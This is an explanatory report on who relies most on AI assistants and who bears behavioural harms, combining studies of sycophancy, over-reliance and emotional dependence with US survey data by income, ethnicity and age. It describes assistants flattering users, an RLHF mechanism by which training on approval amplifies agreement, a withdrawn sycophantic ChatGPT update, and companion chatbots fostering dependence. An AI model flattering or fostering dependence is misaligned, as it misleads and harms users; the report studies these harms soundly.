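# Who relies most on AI assistants and who bears their behavioural harms

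## Reliance, behavioural harm and how to tell whether harm is unequal

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a program built on a large language model that answers people in conversation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best known. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report is a review of the science written with advice from nominees of over 30 countries. Behavioural harm comes from how an assistant behaves towards its user in ordinary use, when nobody intends harm. It differs from the harm people cause by deliberately misusing these systems, for example to run scams or break into computers.

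Researchers have studied sycophancy, over-reliance and emotional dependence more closely than other behavioural harms. It is hard to tell whether these harms fall more heavily on poorer people, ethnic minorities or the young, because the people who use assistants most are not necessarily those who are harmed most.

### Three harms

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or good advice warrant. For example, an assistant might praise a man's courage for planning to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, without mentioning that his plan leaves out the rent. Because users are often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases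 Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a form that fact-checking misses, social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the person instead of a claim. The model can flatter users this way even while contradicting them, as when a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the model replies that their actions make sense.

Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, or using it in place of a skill or service the person needs. For example, a parent might ask how much medicine to give a feverish child, get a confident but wrong answer, and measure out that dose. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can distrust an assistant and still copy its answer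 to save time. Experts can over-rely too, and the paper cites lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the opposite error, under-reliance, as rejecting correct advice. Groups that avoid assistants can therefore also be worse off, because they miss advice that would have helped them.

Emotional dependence is a need for contact with an assistant that the user finds hard to control or that displaces human relationships. For example, someone might open a companion chatbot (one designed or used to act as a friend, partner or character) every night, mean to stop at midnight but carry on until three, and begin to cancel on friends. Researchers usually measure emotional dependence with questionnaires modelled on addiction scales. The items in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of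 young adults, include difficulty controlling use, lost sleep and damaged relationships. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now lists emotional reliance as a safety concern alongside psychosis and suicide. Individual cases can be hard to interpret. One companion user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else", which is consistent with the chatbot being either the cause of that loneliness or the only relief from it.

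### Why training on approval can produce flattery

Developers tune a language model into an assistant partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. If the people choosing lean even slightly towards answers that take the user's side, the reward model picks up the lean and the tuning can enlarge it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. For light tuning, the change in how often the assistant endorses a user's false belief is roughly

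change in agreement ≈ β × Cov(A, r)

where A is 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, r is the answer's reward, β is how hard the tuning pushes, and the covariance runs over the answers the model would have given before tuning. The right-hand side is positive when agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. It shrinks towards zero when the untuned model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because then there is little for the tuning to select from. To see how often real reward models have the wrong lean, Shapira and colleagues wrote users' mistakes into factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and had public reward models score them. Agreement came out ahead on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On the rest, the same pressure pushed towards the truth.

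Something like this may have happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that flattered users and later withdrew it. OpenAI attributed the flattery to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

People's preference for flattery is weaker than commonly believed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three public collections of human choices and found that people favoured the more agreeable answer by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference was often largest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, however, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the margin was slightly negative.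 The preference therefore depends on who does the rating and under what instructions. The Meta study did not train models on these choices, and the formula above implies that even a small preference is enough to start the drift.

Personal information about the user can also make a trained assistant more sycophantic. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, and the effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Still, many assistants now store information about their users, so regular users may well get more sycophantic answers than new users do.

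### Use is not dependence

Discussions of heavy use often fail to distinguish between ever using an assistant, using it often, using it for personal matters, and depending on it. An accountant who sends forty queries a day and stops when work ends is a heavy user but isn't emotionally dependent on the assistant. A widower who talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes each evening may depend on it a great deal, even though he uses it far less.

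In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) measured several of these separately by surveying 114 American adults again a year after an earlier experiment. Most used AI often, but the average score for problematic use was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Problematic use here means use that a person struggles to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. It correlated at 0.44 with how often people used AI and at 0.69 with using AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties.

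Part of that difference may come from the questions themselves, since the problematic-use scale includes turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Suh and colleagues also took both measurements in the same survey, so they cannot say which came first. Even allowing for these limitations, frequency of use looks like a poor measure of dependence. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or about a million people, show signs of heightened attachment.

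### The arithmetic of unequal harm

A simple identity keeps these distinctions straight:

harm per person = share exposed × exposure per exposed person × harm per unit of exposure

Exposure here means use of the kind that carries the risk in question. Hours spent fixing spreadsheets do not count towards emotional dependence.

In a hypothetical group A, 10% of people use AI assistants in a risky way, each for 50 hours a year, and one harm occurs per 10,000 hours of that use. Among 100,000 people, that makes 10,000 risky users, 500,000 hours and 50 harms a year. Group B has twice the share of risky users, but the number of harms among its members also depends on the rate of harm per hour of use, which no usage survey collects.

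| Group | Share exposed | Hours a year per exposed person | Harms per 10,000 hours | Harms per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| B, same harm per hour as A | 20% | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| B, double the harm per hour | 20% | 50 | 2 | 200 |
| B, half the harm per hour | 20% | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |

A survey would find identical usage in all three versions of group B, although one version suffers four times the harm of group A and another suffers no more than A does. An experiment can miss differences in usage. If a trial assigned volunteers from both groups to 50 hours with an assistant, it might find the same rate of harm in each, but group B would still have twice the harms outside the trial because twice as many of its members use the assistant. Cheng and colleagues concluded from their experiments on flattery that anyone can be susceptible, since accounting for people's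 traits barely changed the effect. That conclusion concerns harm per exposure, so one group could still suffer much more harm than another if it uses assistants more.

Road-safety researchers have used this kind of breakdown for years. In *Gender and age differences in components of traffic-related pedestrian death rates*, Onieva-García, Martínez-Ruiz and colleagues (2016) split Spanish pedestrian death rates into exposure to traffic, collisions per unit of exposure, and deaths per collision. Among people aged 35 to 44, men's death rate was about four times women's, although men had only 0.82 times the exposure. Men had 1.45 times the collision risk and 3.37 times the chance of dying once hit. Someone who measured only exposure would have wrongly concluded that women had the higher death rate.

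Alcohol gives an example closer to social inequality. Katikireddi, Whitley and colleagues (2017), in *Socioeconomic status as an effect modifier of alcohol consumption and harm*, linked health surveys of 50,236 people in Scotland to hospital and death records. Drinking differed little between social groups, yet the most disadvantaged had more than three times the rate of alcohol-caused admissions and deaths. People with no qualifications had 3.76 times the risk of graduates. Adjusting for how much and how they drank reduced this only to 3.44, and adjusting for smoking and body weight as well reduced it to 2.50. Researchers call this pattern the alcohol harm paradox, and *The alcohol harm paradox* describes it as more harm per litre. Nobody has shown an equivalent "harm per hour" gradient for AI assistants. But the Scottish study shows that groups with similar use can suffer very unequal harm,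 and that measuring consumption alone would have missed nearly all of that inequality.

The identity holds exactly only when the last term is the group's own average, total harms divided by total hours. That average can depend on how the hours are distributed within the group. If risk climbs steeply after the first few hundred hours, a group whose use is concentrated in a few people will suffer more harm than one that spreads the same hours evenly. The identity also does not establish cause, because some harms that happen during use would have happened without it.

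### What each kind of evidence measures

Population surveys measure the share of people exposed to AI assistants. They measure the amount of exposure less reliably, because people misremember how long they spend on things. They capture exposure to a specific risk only if they include questions about what people used the assistant for. Companies' conversation logs record the amount and kind of use much better, but each company's logs cover only its own customers and seldom include their income or ethnicity.

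Observational studies compare harm among light and heavy users, which gives a rough estimate of harm per exposure. But lonely people may use chatbots more because they are lonely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, calls for long-running studies with comparison groups for this reason. Randomised experiments address this problem by assigning the exposure. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did both kinds of study. They analysed real ChatGPT conversations in combination with user surveys, and ran a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 participants. A trial like that can estimate the average effect of a feature or a type of use over a month. It can show whether the effect is larger for some people (for example, whether age is a moderator) only if it includes enough of them, and it cannot show how many of them are exposed in ordinary life.

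In audits of models, researchers ask an assistant the same question while changing the information it has about the user. These audits measure how much the assistant contributes to harm per exposure, but not whether people act on its answers. Clinical reports and court records start with someone who has already been harmed. They can establish that a kind of harm occurs and suggest how, but they don't count the users who were not harmed. Conversations that users choose to publish have the same limitation. The *Anthropomorphism* review describes an analysis of 35,390 excerpts shared by users of Replika, a companion app. The analysis found harassment, verbal abuse and content related to self-harm, but could not estimate how common any of it was.

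### Three hypotheses

One view is that harm follows social disadvantage. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) warns that systems which look open to everyone may in practice "concentrate harm among already vulnerable groups". *Assessing the Effects on Health Inequalities of Differential Exposure and Differential Susceptibility*, a study of air pollution and noise in Barcelona, describes two ways this could happen. Poorer people may be exposed to more of a hazard, and the same dose may hurt them more. Both could apply to assistants, since someone who cannot afford a doctor may ask a chatbot instead and then have no doctor to catch its mistakes. *Conceptualizing the Mechanisms of Social Determinants of Health* argues that studying either route alone only partly explains health inequities. If this hypothesis is right, a gap in harm between rich and poor should remain among people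 who are equally ill and equally isolated.

The vulnerable groups in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, however, include people with restricted access to care and also people with few friends or poor mental health, who are found at every income level. The second hypothesis is that individual circumstances like these explain most of the differences in harm. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that the link between companion use and well-being depends on the purpose and intensity of use and on the support a person has offline. Bengio and colleagues raise the concern that people with existing mental health problems may both use AI more and be more susceptible to it, which would raise two terms of the identity together. If the second hypothesis is right, income and ethnicity matter mainly where they are correlated with isolation or illness.

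The follow-up by Suh and colleagues fits neither hypothesis well. Nine characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in problematic use. Only age predicted it, with older people reporting more problems; race, education, loneliness and a mental health condition recorded at the start did not. Income was not among the nine. The sample included eleven Black and three Hispanic participants, and people who dropped out were more likely to have reported a mental health condition than those who stayed (74% against 47%). Suh and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which seems right.

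The third hypothesis is that heavier use by underserved groups mostly meets a need and may benefit them on balance. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) notes that an always-available safe space appeals to people without traditional support, such as LGBTQ people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) says companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress, and describes a trial in which a chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Bengio and colleagues report small-to-moderate benefits for depression from chatbots built for mental health care, though general-purpose assistants respond inconsistently to prompts about suicide. Even if a group benefits on average, a few of its members could be seriously harmed.

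More than one of these hypotheses can be true. Poverty often brings illness and isolation, so a raw gap in harm by income fits the first two equally well. Only a comparison of similarly isolated people at different incomes would tell them apart. The identity counts harms and leaves out benefits, so the third hypothesis needs a different comparison, with what people would have had without the assistant. Someone awake at two in the morning with no doctor to call may have had no other help.

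## Surveys of adults: how use differs by income, ethnicity and age

In the United States, the share of adults who use chatbots rises with income and falls steeply after age 50. It is much higher among Asian Americans than among White, Black or Hispanic Americans, whose rates are nearly the same.

The most detailed figures come from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them every day. Daily use by age comes from Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), and daily use by ethnicity from its *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026). The third column of figures below divides daily use by any use, to show what share of each group's users use chatbots every day.

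| Group | Any use | Daily use | Daily users as a share of users | Respondents | Margin of error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 24% | 49% | 5,119 | ±1.6 |
| Lower income | 41% | not published | – | – | – |
| Middle income | 49% | not published | – | – | – |
| Upper income | 66% | not published | – | – | – |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 47% | 723 | ±4.3 |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 56% | 1,774 | ±2.6 |
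| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 45% | 1,323 | ±2.9 |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 30% | 1,290 | ±3.0 |
| White | 46% | 20% | 43% | 3,117 | ±1.9 |
| Hispanic | 49% | 26% | 53% | 683 | ±4.4 |
| Black | 49% | 24% | 49% | 505 | ±4.9 |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% | 47% | 67% | 554 | ±5.6 |

### Income

Pew sorts people into income tiers after adjusting for household size and local prices. For a household of three, the lower tier ends at about $51,900 a year and the upper tier begins at about $155,600. Upper-income adults are 1.6 times as likely as lower-income adults to use a chatbot. If users in both groups had the same habits, each lower-income user would have to suffer 1.6 times as much harm for the two groups to have equal harm per adult, counting those who don't use chatbots.

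Pew publishes income figures only for any use, not for frequency, so lower-income users could be fewer but use chatbots more often. The difference in frequency would have to be large to reverse the order, though. If upper-income users are daily users at the average rate of 49%, then about 32% of all upper-income adults use chatbots daily. To match that, 79% of lower-income users would have to be daily users, a higher share than for any group in the table. The figures don't measure hours, so someone who talks to a chatbot all evening counts the same as someone who asks it for one recipe a day.

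The Census Bureau (2026) found a steeper rise in use with income when it surveyed about 30,000 households in June 2025. According to USAFacts' summary of the data, *How many Americans are using AI*, use was 40.2% in households earning under $25,000 and 76.7% in those earning $150,000 or more. But the bureau asked a looser question, whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. Higher-income households tend to have more adults who might have used it, so the question probably exaggerates the rise. It may also explain why people aged 40 to 54 reported more use (65.2%) than people aged 25 to 39 (62.6%), since a 48-year-old mother who has never used ChatGPT counts as a user if her son does his homework with it.

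In *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a study from the Phoenix Center think tank, Ford and Ford (2026) ran regressions on 7,209 of the Census responses. The raw gap in AI use between the lowest and highest income groups was 37 points. Holding age, education, ethnicity, sex, remote working and city residence constant cut it to 21. Use among households earning between $25,000 and $50,000 was statistically indistinguishable from use among those earning less, and the difference appeared above $50,000. After these adjustments, a graduate degree was associated with a bigger difference in use than any income band, at 26 points over people who had never been to college. The adjusted figures help explain why poorer people use AI less, but the raw gap is the right one for working out who is exposed, because it includes the differences in education and other characteristics that accompany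 income.

Ford and Ford also counted how many of seven purposes, such as finding facts or helping with schoolwork, each household used AI for. Among households that used AI, income barely predicted this count except in the top band. This is the closest measure in these surveys of how intensity of use varies with income, and it gives no sign that poorer users are heavier users. However, it counts kinds of use and not time spent, so someone who talked to a chatbot for six hours a day and used AI for nothing else would score one.

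It is unclear whether cost keeps poorer adults from using chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% worries about personal data and 29% not knowing how. Cost was not among the five reasons Pew offered. Ford and Ford found that about a third of non-users had deliberately opted out of AI, and that opting out was not systematically related to income.

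### Ethnicity

In Pew's survey, nearly half of Asian adults use chatbots daily, compared with about a quarter or less of every other group. Pew interviewed people in English and Spanish, so these figures leave out Asian Americans who speak neither well enough to respond. Those people might use chatbots less than average, or they might use them often for translation.

Pew Research Center notes that Asian adults' higher use persists after accounting for gender, age, income and education, but doesn't give the adjusted figure. As a rough guide, Ford and Ford's regressions on Census data found Asian respondents 21 percentage points more likely than White respondents to report household use, and 10 points more likely after adjusting for factors such as education, income and working from home. About half the gap in that survey is therefore associated with these factors, and the rest is unexplained.

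The differences among the other three groups are small enough that some could be due to chance. Hispanic and Black adults are each 3 points ahead of White adults on any use, which is within sampling error. For daily use, combining Pew's margins of error gives a margin of roughly 4 points for the difference between two of these groups. Hispanic adults' 6-point lead over White adults exceeds that margin, but Black adults' 4-point lead falls just short. Hispanic adults are also younger on average, which could explain some of their lead.

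The Census data are inconclusive, but they give little support to the claim that Black or Hispanic Americans use general-purpose assistants much more than White Americans. USAFacts reports household use of 50.3% for Hispanic respondents and 46.6% for Black respondents, both below the 57.3% for White respondents. Ford and Ford, using the same survey, find higher use among Black respondents (52.2%) than Hispanic respondents (45.2%). Black adults also outnumber Hispanic adults in their weighted sample (14.2% against 11.7%), the opposite of the US population, so they may have coded or weighted ethnicity differently. After adjustment, neither group differed significantly from White respondents.

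### Age

People in their thirties and forties have caught up with people in their twenties on both any use and daily use, and the remaining differences could be due to sampling error. In August 2024, Pew found the younger group 14 points ahead on any use. Adults aged 65 and over remain far behind, and those who do use chatbots are the least likely to use them daily. Older users also use AI for fewer purposes. Ford and Ford report a coefficient of −0.54 for people in their sixties, which they read as 54% fewer purposes than users under 30. The exact conversion for this type of model is 1 − e^(−0.54), or about 42% fewer. Only the difference for people over 70 is larger.

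Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots "Have you ever used" one, and counted everyone else as a non-user. In 2026 it asked all respondents "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never used it again could say yes to the older question but would probably say no to the newer one. The new wording should have lowered the figure, so it is unlikely to explain the rise from 33% to 49%, though the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

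The age pattern also depends on the product. ChatGPT use falls from 61% among adults under 30 to 19% among those aged 65 and over. Use of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, varies less with age. Pew Research Center found that 17% of adults under 30 use it, compared with 22% of those aged 30 to 49 and 19% of those aged 50 to 64, probably because many people encounter it in office software. Character.ai, where users talk to invented characters, is used by 7% of adults under 30 and 1% of those over 50. Pew asked only half its sample about Character.ai, so the 7% represents about 25 young adults. Surveys of "chatbot use" combine these products, even though an hour of Copilot and an hour of Character.ai carry very different risks of emotional dependence.

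Some older people whom Pew counts as non-users still read AI answers. Among adults aged 65 and over, 38% say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, compared with 23% who use a chatbot. Those summaries also expose readers to the risk of over-relying on a wrong answer.

### Use at work

Four organisations surveyed American workers about AI in the first half of 2026: Pew, Gallup, the Census Bureau and the Real-Time Population Survey. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports Gallup's February results, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) presents the Census Bureau's findings, and Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026) describes the Real-Time Population Survey.

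| What counted as use | Who answered | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever using a chatbot for tasks at work (Gottfried and colleagues) | Employed adults | February 2026 | 38% |
| Using AI in one's role at least a few times a year (Kemp) | Employees | February 2026 | 50% |
| Having used AI for any of 11 job tasks (Census Bureau) | Workers | March 2026 | 55% |
| Using generative AI for one's job (Nordqvist) | Employed adults aged 18–64 | May 2026 | 45% |

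The first three surveys took place within about two months of each other, but their results differ by 17 points. Much of that difference probably comes from what respondents thought the questions covered. Pew asked about chatbots, while the Census Bureau gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI. The Census Bureau then asked about a list of tasks, which tends to help people remember.

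The figures for daily use agree much better. Gallup found in February that 13% of employees used AI every day. In the Census survey, 55% of workers said they had used AI at work, and 24% of those said they had done so every day in the last week, which also comes to 13% of workers. Daily users are likely to report their use however the question is worded, while someone who once asked Copilot to fix a sentence could answer either way. By August, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* put daily use at 16%, with 53% using AI at work at least a few times a year.

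Workers with more education and better jobs tend to use AI more. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology use it daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and 8% to 17% in the other industries. The Census Bureau found that 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree had used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those whose education ended at high school. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), another Gallup analysis, reports that people who use AI at work are more likely to already hold good-quality jobs.

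This makes the income gap in general use harder to interpret. Some of the gap must come from who has a desk job. A lawyer who drafts contracts with an assistant has a lot of exposure to over-reliance but little to emotional dependence. If work accounts for most of the gap, the difference in use outside work could be much smaller than the one between Pew's 41% and 66%. Pew does publish work use by ethnicity, and the rates are nearly identical for White, Hispanic and Black workers (36%, 37% and 36%) but higher for Asian workers (60%).

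Men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots at all (50% and 47%), but Gottfried and colleagues found that 27% of men and 20% of women use them daily. A report that covered only whether people use chatbots would have missed most of this difference, and the same could be true of differences by income.

### Who answers surveys

Pew and Gallup use probability samples, in which researchers choose people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Pew's list is a file of postal addresses that covers an estimated 90% to 98%. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, often by clicking on something online. These samples tend to attract heavy internet users, who are more likely to use chatbots.

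Verasight, a survey company, mixes the two methods, recruiting through random addresses, random text messages and online targeting. In its *Six-in-ten Americans used AI tools in the past month*, 61% of adults said in June 2025 that they had used AI tools in the past month. The Census survey of the same month got 57%, although it should have been higher because it covered whole households over two months. A few days later, in Verasight's *Half of Americans rarely or never use generative AI*, only 30% said they never used generative AI. Eight months later, Pew found that 51% did not use chatbots. Pew weights its sample to match how often Americans use the internet, and Verasight does not list internet use among its weights, which may explain part of the difference, and question wording may explain the rest. Here too, the figures for daily use are easier to reconcile, since Verasight's 19% in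 June 2025 and Pew's 24% in February 2026 are consistent with a steady rise.

Most people randomly selected for these surveys do not take part. Of the people Pew invites, 12% answer the recruitment survey, 74% of those agree to join its panel, 40% of those who agreed were still active in February 2026, and 87% of the members it then sampled responded. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of 3%. The Census Bureau, which calls its survey experimental, expected 17% of newly invited households to join and 55% of members to answer each survey, or about 9% overall (*High Frequency Surveys HTOPS January, February, Replenishment Supporting Statement B*).

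A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't in ways the weighting misses. Weighting can correct a shortage of young men without degrees, but not the bias that arises if those who enjoy online surveys are also more likely to enjoy chatbots. Comparisons by income need particular caution because Pew does not weight on income directly and relies on education and other traits as proxies. The published margins of error don't include any such bias.

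Self-reporting also introduces errors. Pew's top category is "almost constantly", and respondents decide what that means. People also lose track of what counts as AI, and they can't accurately report using software they don't notice. In the same survey, 36% said they interact with AI at least several times a day, more than twice the 16% who said they use chatbots that often, though other AI products explain some of that gap.

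The largest limitation of these surveys for studying harm is that they include few heavy users. About 4% of adults told Pew they use chatbots almost constantly, which is about 200 respondents. Around a tenth of the whole sample is Black, so perhaps 20 of those 200 are, and splitting them by income would leave a handful in each tier. Although a survey of 5,000 people can describe ordinary use in a large group quite well, researchers can learn very little from it about the heaviest users in a small group.

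### Outside the United States

The gap between countries is far wider than any gap within the United States. Liu and Wang, reviewed by Ford and Ford, used website traffic for 40 generative AI tools in more than 200 economies. Low-income countries, home to several hundred million people, accounted for less than 1% of ChatGPT traffic. These data count website visits, so they miss people who reach an assistant through a messaging app. They also date from early 2024, before much of the recent growth.

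In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 100,000 workers in occupations that AI could affect. As in the United States, younger workers and men were more likely to use chatbots. Many non-users said their employers restricted use or that they needed training. Telling workers what the technology could do changed their beliefs but hardly changed their use. That fits Pew's finding that most non-users aren't interested, and it suggests that gaps in use won't close just because more people hear about chatbots.

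Pew's income figures don't show whether poorer people, though less likely to use AI assistants, use them more heavily once they start. The closest evidence comes from Bassignana, Curry and Hovy, who surveyed 1,000 adults in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 of their real prompts. According to Ford and Ford's summary, people of higher socioeconomic status used chatbots more often, and more for writing, coding and data analysis, while people of lower status leaned towards entertainment and general knowledge. This is evidence against heavier use among poorer users, but people who volunteer their chat history are an unusual group, and the result needs repeating on a probability sample.

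## Surveys of adults who seek health advice or emotional support

Black and Hispanic Americans use chatbots about as much as White Americans do, but are roughly twice as likely to use them for emotional support. Richer adults are more likely to ask a chatbot about their health, but poorer users more often say they ask because they can't afford a doctor.

### Emotional support and companionship

In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked people what they used chatbots for. The last column below shows how common emotional support is among each group's chatbot users, calculated by dividing the share of the group who used chatbots for emotional support by the share who used them at all.

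| Group | Any use | Medical advice | Companionship | Emotional support or advice | Emotional support as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 46% | 18% | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 23% | 7% | 13% | 27% |
| Black | 49% | 21% | 5% | 15% | 31% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% | 39% | 9% | 17% | 24% |

Asian adults have the highest rate of emotional use, largely because a large share of them use chatbots. Among chatbot users, Black adults have the highest rate, twice that of White adults. Only a minority of each group uses chatbots this way. Pew's totals for all adults are 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship, according to the technology news site The Next Web (2026).

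If Pew put the question to its whole sample, the margin of error on the difference between Black and White adults is about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain an 8-point gap. Chance could explain the differences among Black, Hispanic and Asian adults. On companionship, the 3-point gap between Black and White adults barely exceeds its margin of error.

Age could account for some of the ethnic gap. One in five adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), and Hispanic adults are younger on average than White adults. Pew does not report adjusting its emotional support figures for age. It also asked only whether people "ever" use chatbots this way, not how often.

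### Mental health advice and insurance

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, asked 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 whether they had used AI for health advice in the past year. Overall, 29% had used it for physical health advice, and this rate did not differ by ethnicity or insurance. For mental health advice, the rate was 16% overall, but 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured adults. It was 21% among Black adults, 19% among Hispanic adults and 12% among White adults. It also fell with age, from 28% among those aged 18 to 29, to 18% among those aged 30 to 49 and 8% among those aged 50 and over.

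KFF's 16% is higher than Pew's 10% partly because it includes people who looked up the symptoms of depression. Only 9% of adults told KFF they had talked through personal concerns with AI as they would with a companion, which is close to Pew's figure for emotional support.

The margin of error is 3 points for KFF's full sample and 8 points for the 234 people who had used AI for mental health. KFF does not list margins by ethnicity or insurance for this poll. If about a tenth of the sample lacked insurance, the margin on their 30% would be at least 8 points, and the gap with insured adults would still hold. The ethnic gaps are less certain, because the margins in a later KFF poll nearly twice as large were 6 points for Black adults and 7 for Hispanic adults, and they were probably wider in this one. Pew found the same gaps in a much larger sample, which is stronger evidence for them than KFF's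 percentages alone.

KFF also warns that age, ethnicity and insurance overlap, since younger adults and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured. If the uninsured share were 20 points higher among Hispanic adults than among White adults, the 16-point gap in use between uninsured and insured people would account for about 3 points (0.20 × 16) of the 7-point Hispanic–White gap. Age could account for a few more, so the two factors together might explain most of the gap. This explanation works less well for Black adults, whom KFF does not single out as more often uninsured.

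*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for more characteristics and still found a gap between racial and ethnic groups. It surveyed 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 from an online panel in October 2025 about how often they used AI to discuss or deal with mental health concerns. After accounting for age, income, education, employment, psychological symptoms and past counselling, Black respondents had 2.1 times the odds of White respondents of using AI this way at least weekly, and Hispanic respondents had 1.4 times the odds. Odds ratios overstate differences in probability when the behaviour is common. For example, if 30% of White respondents used AI this way at least weekly, 2.1 times the odds would mean that about 47% of otherwise similar Black respondents did.

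Black respondents were also more likely than White respondents to be heavy users. Heavy use meant daily use, at least half an hour on five or six days a week, or at least an hour on three or four. The odds were 2.8 times as high for Black respondents, but the sample had only 99 heavy users, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.7. Income was not clearly related to weekly or heavy use. People outside the labour force had half the odds of weekly use, and people with no one to confide in were no more likely to use AI than those with close friends.

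The panel was opt-in, however, so it probably overstates how common such use is. In a typical week, 35% of its members used AI for mental health, while KFF's figures for adults under 50 were between 18% and 28% for a whole year. Comparisons between groups in the panel are more useful than its totals, as long as its Black and White members differ from the wider population in similar ways. Ueda and colleagues did not adjust for insurance either, which could still explain part of the ethnic gap.

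Gore (2026), in *Black Adults Turn to AI for Mental Health Support, Survey Finds*, reports on a survey by Word in Black, a network of Black newspapers. About 4 in 10 Black adults in the survey use AI for mental health advice, nearly twice KFF's 21%. Many of them doubted that AI understands Black experiences. The respondents were self-selected. The St. Louis American carried an open invitation to a survey on "AI and mental health", which people who already used chatbots for that purpose had the most reason to answer. Ueda and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving AI out of their invitation. KFF's figure is a more reliable estimate of the share of Black adults who use AI for mental health.

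### Why richer adults ask more and poorer users cite cost

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults about eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot, such as working out the cause of a symptom or understanding a lab result (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). It found that 34% used one for at least one of these reasons, including 28% of lower-income adults, 33% of middle-income adults and 48% of upper-income adults. The margin of error is 1.8 points for the full sample and wider for each income tier, but the 20-point gap between lower-income and upper-income adults is too large for sampling error to explain.

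Nearly all of that gap arises because upper-income adults are more likely to use chatbots at all. They are 1.7 times as likely as lower-income adults to use a chatbot for health, and in Pew's February survey they were 1.6 times as likely to use one for any purpose. Dividing the June figures for health use by the February figures for any use suggests that about two-thirds of lower- and middle-income chatbot users ask about health, compared with just under three-quarters of upper-income users. These fractions are rough because the surveys were four months apart and worded their questions differently.

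People's reasons for asking differ more by income. In KFF's poll, 19% of all AI health users called the cost of seeing a provider a major reason, compared with 32% of those with household incomes under $40,000. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 25% of this lower-income group cited having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment. The margin of error is 6 points for all 458 health users and must be wider for the lower-income group alone.

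The two surveys fit together once the percentages of users become percentages of adults:

adults using AI for health because of cost = adults using AI for health × users who cite cost

For lower-income adults, this gives 28% × 32%, or about 9%. For upper-income adults to reach the same 9%, 19% of their users would have to cite cost. The average for all users is 19%, and poorer users raise it, so the figure for upper-income users is almost certainly lower. If it were 10%, about 5% of upper-income adults would be using AI for health because of cost. The result is approximate because Pew and KFF define their income groups differently, but it shows how richer people can use chatbots more for health overall while poorer people use them more because of the cost of seeing a doctor.

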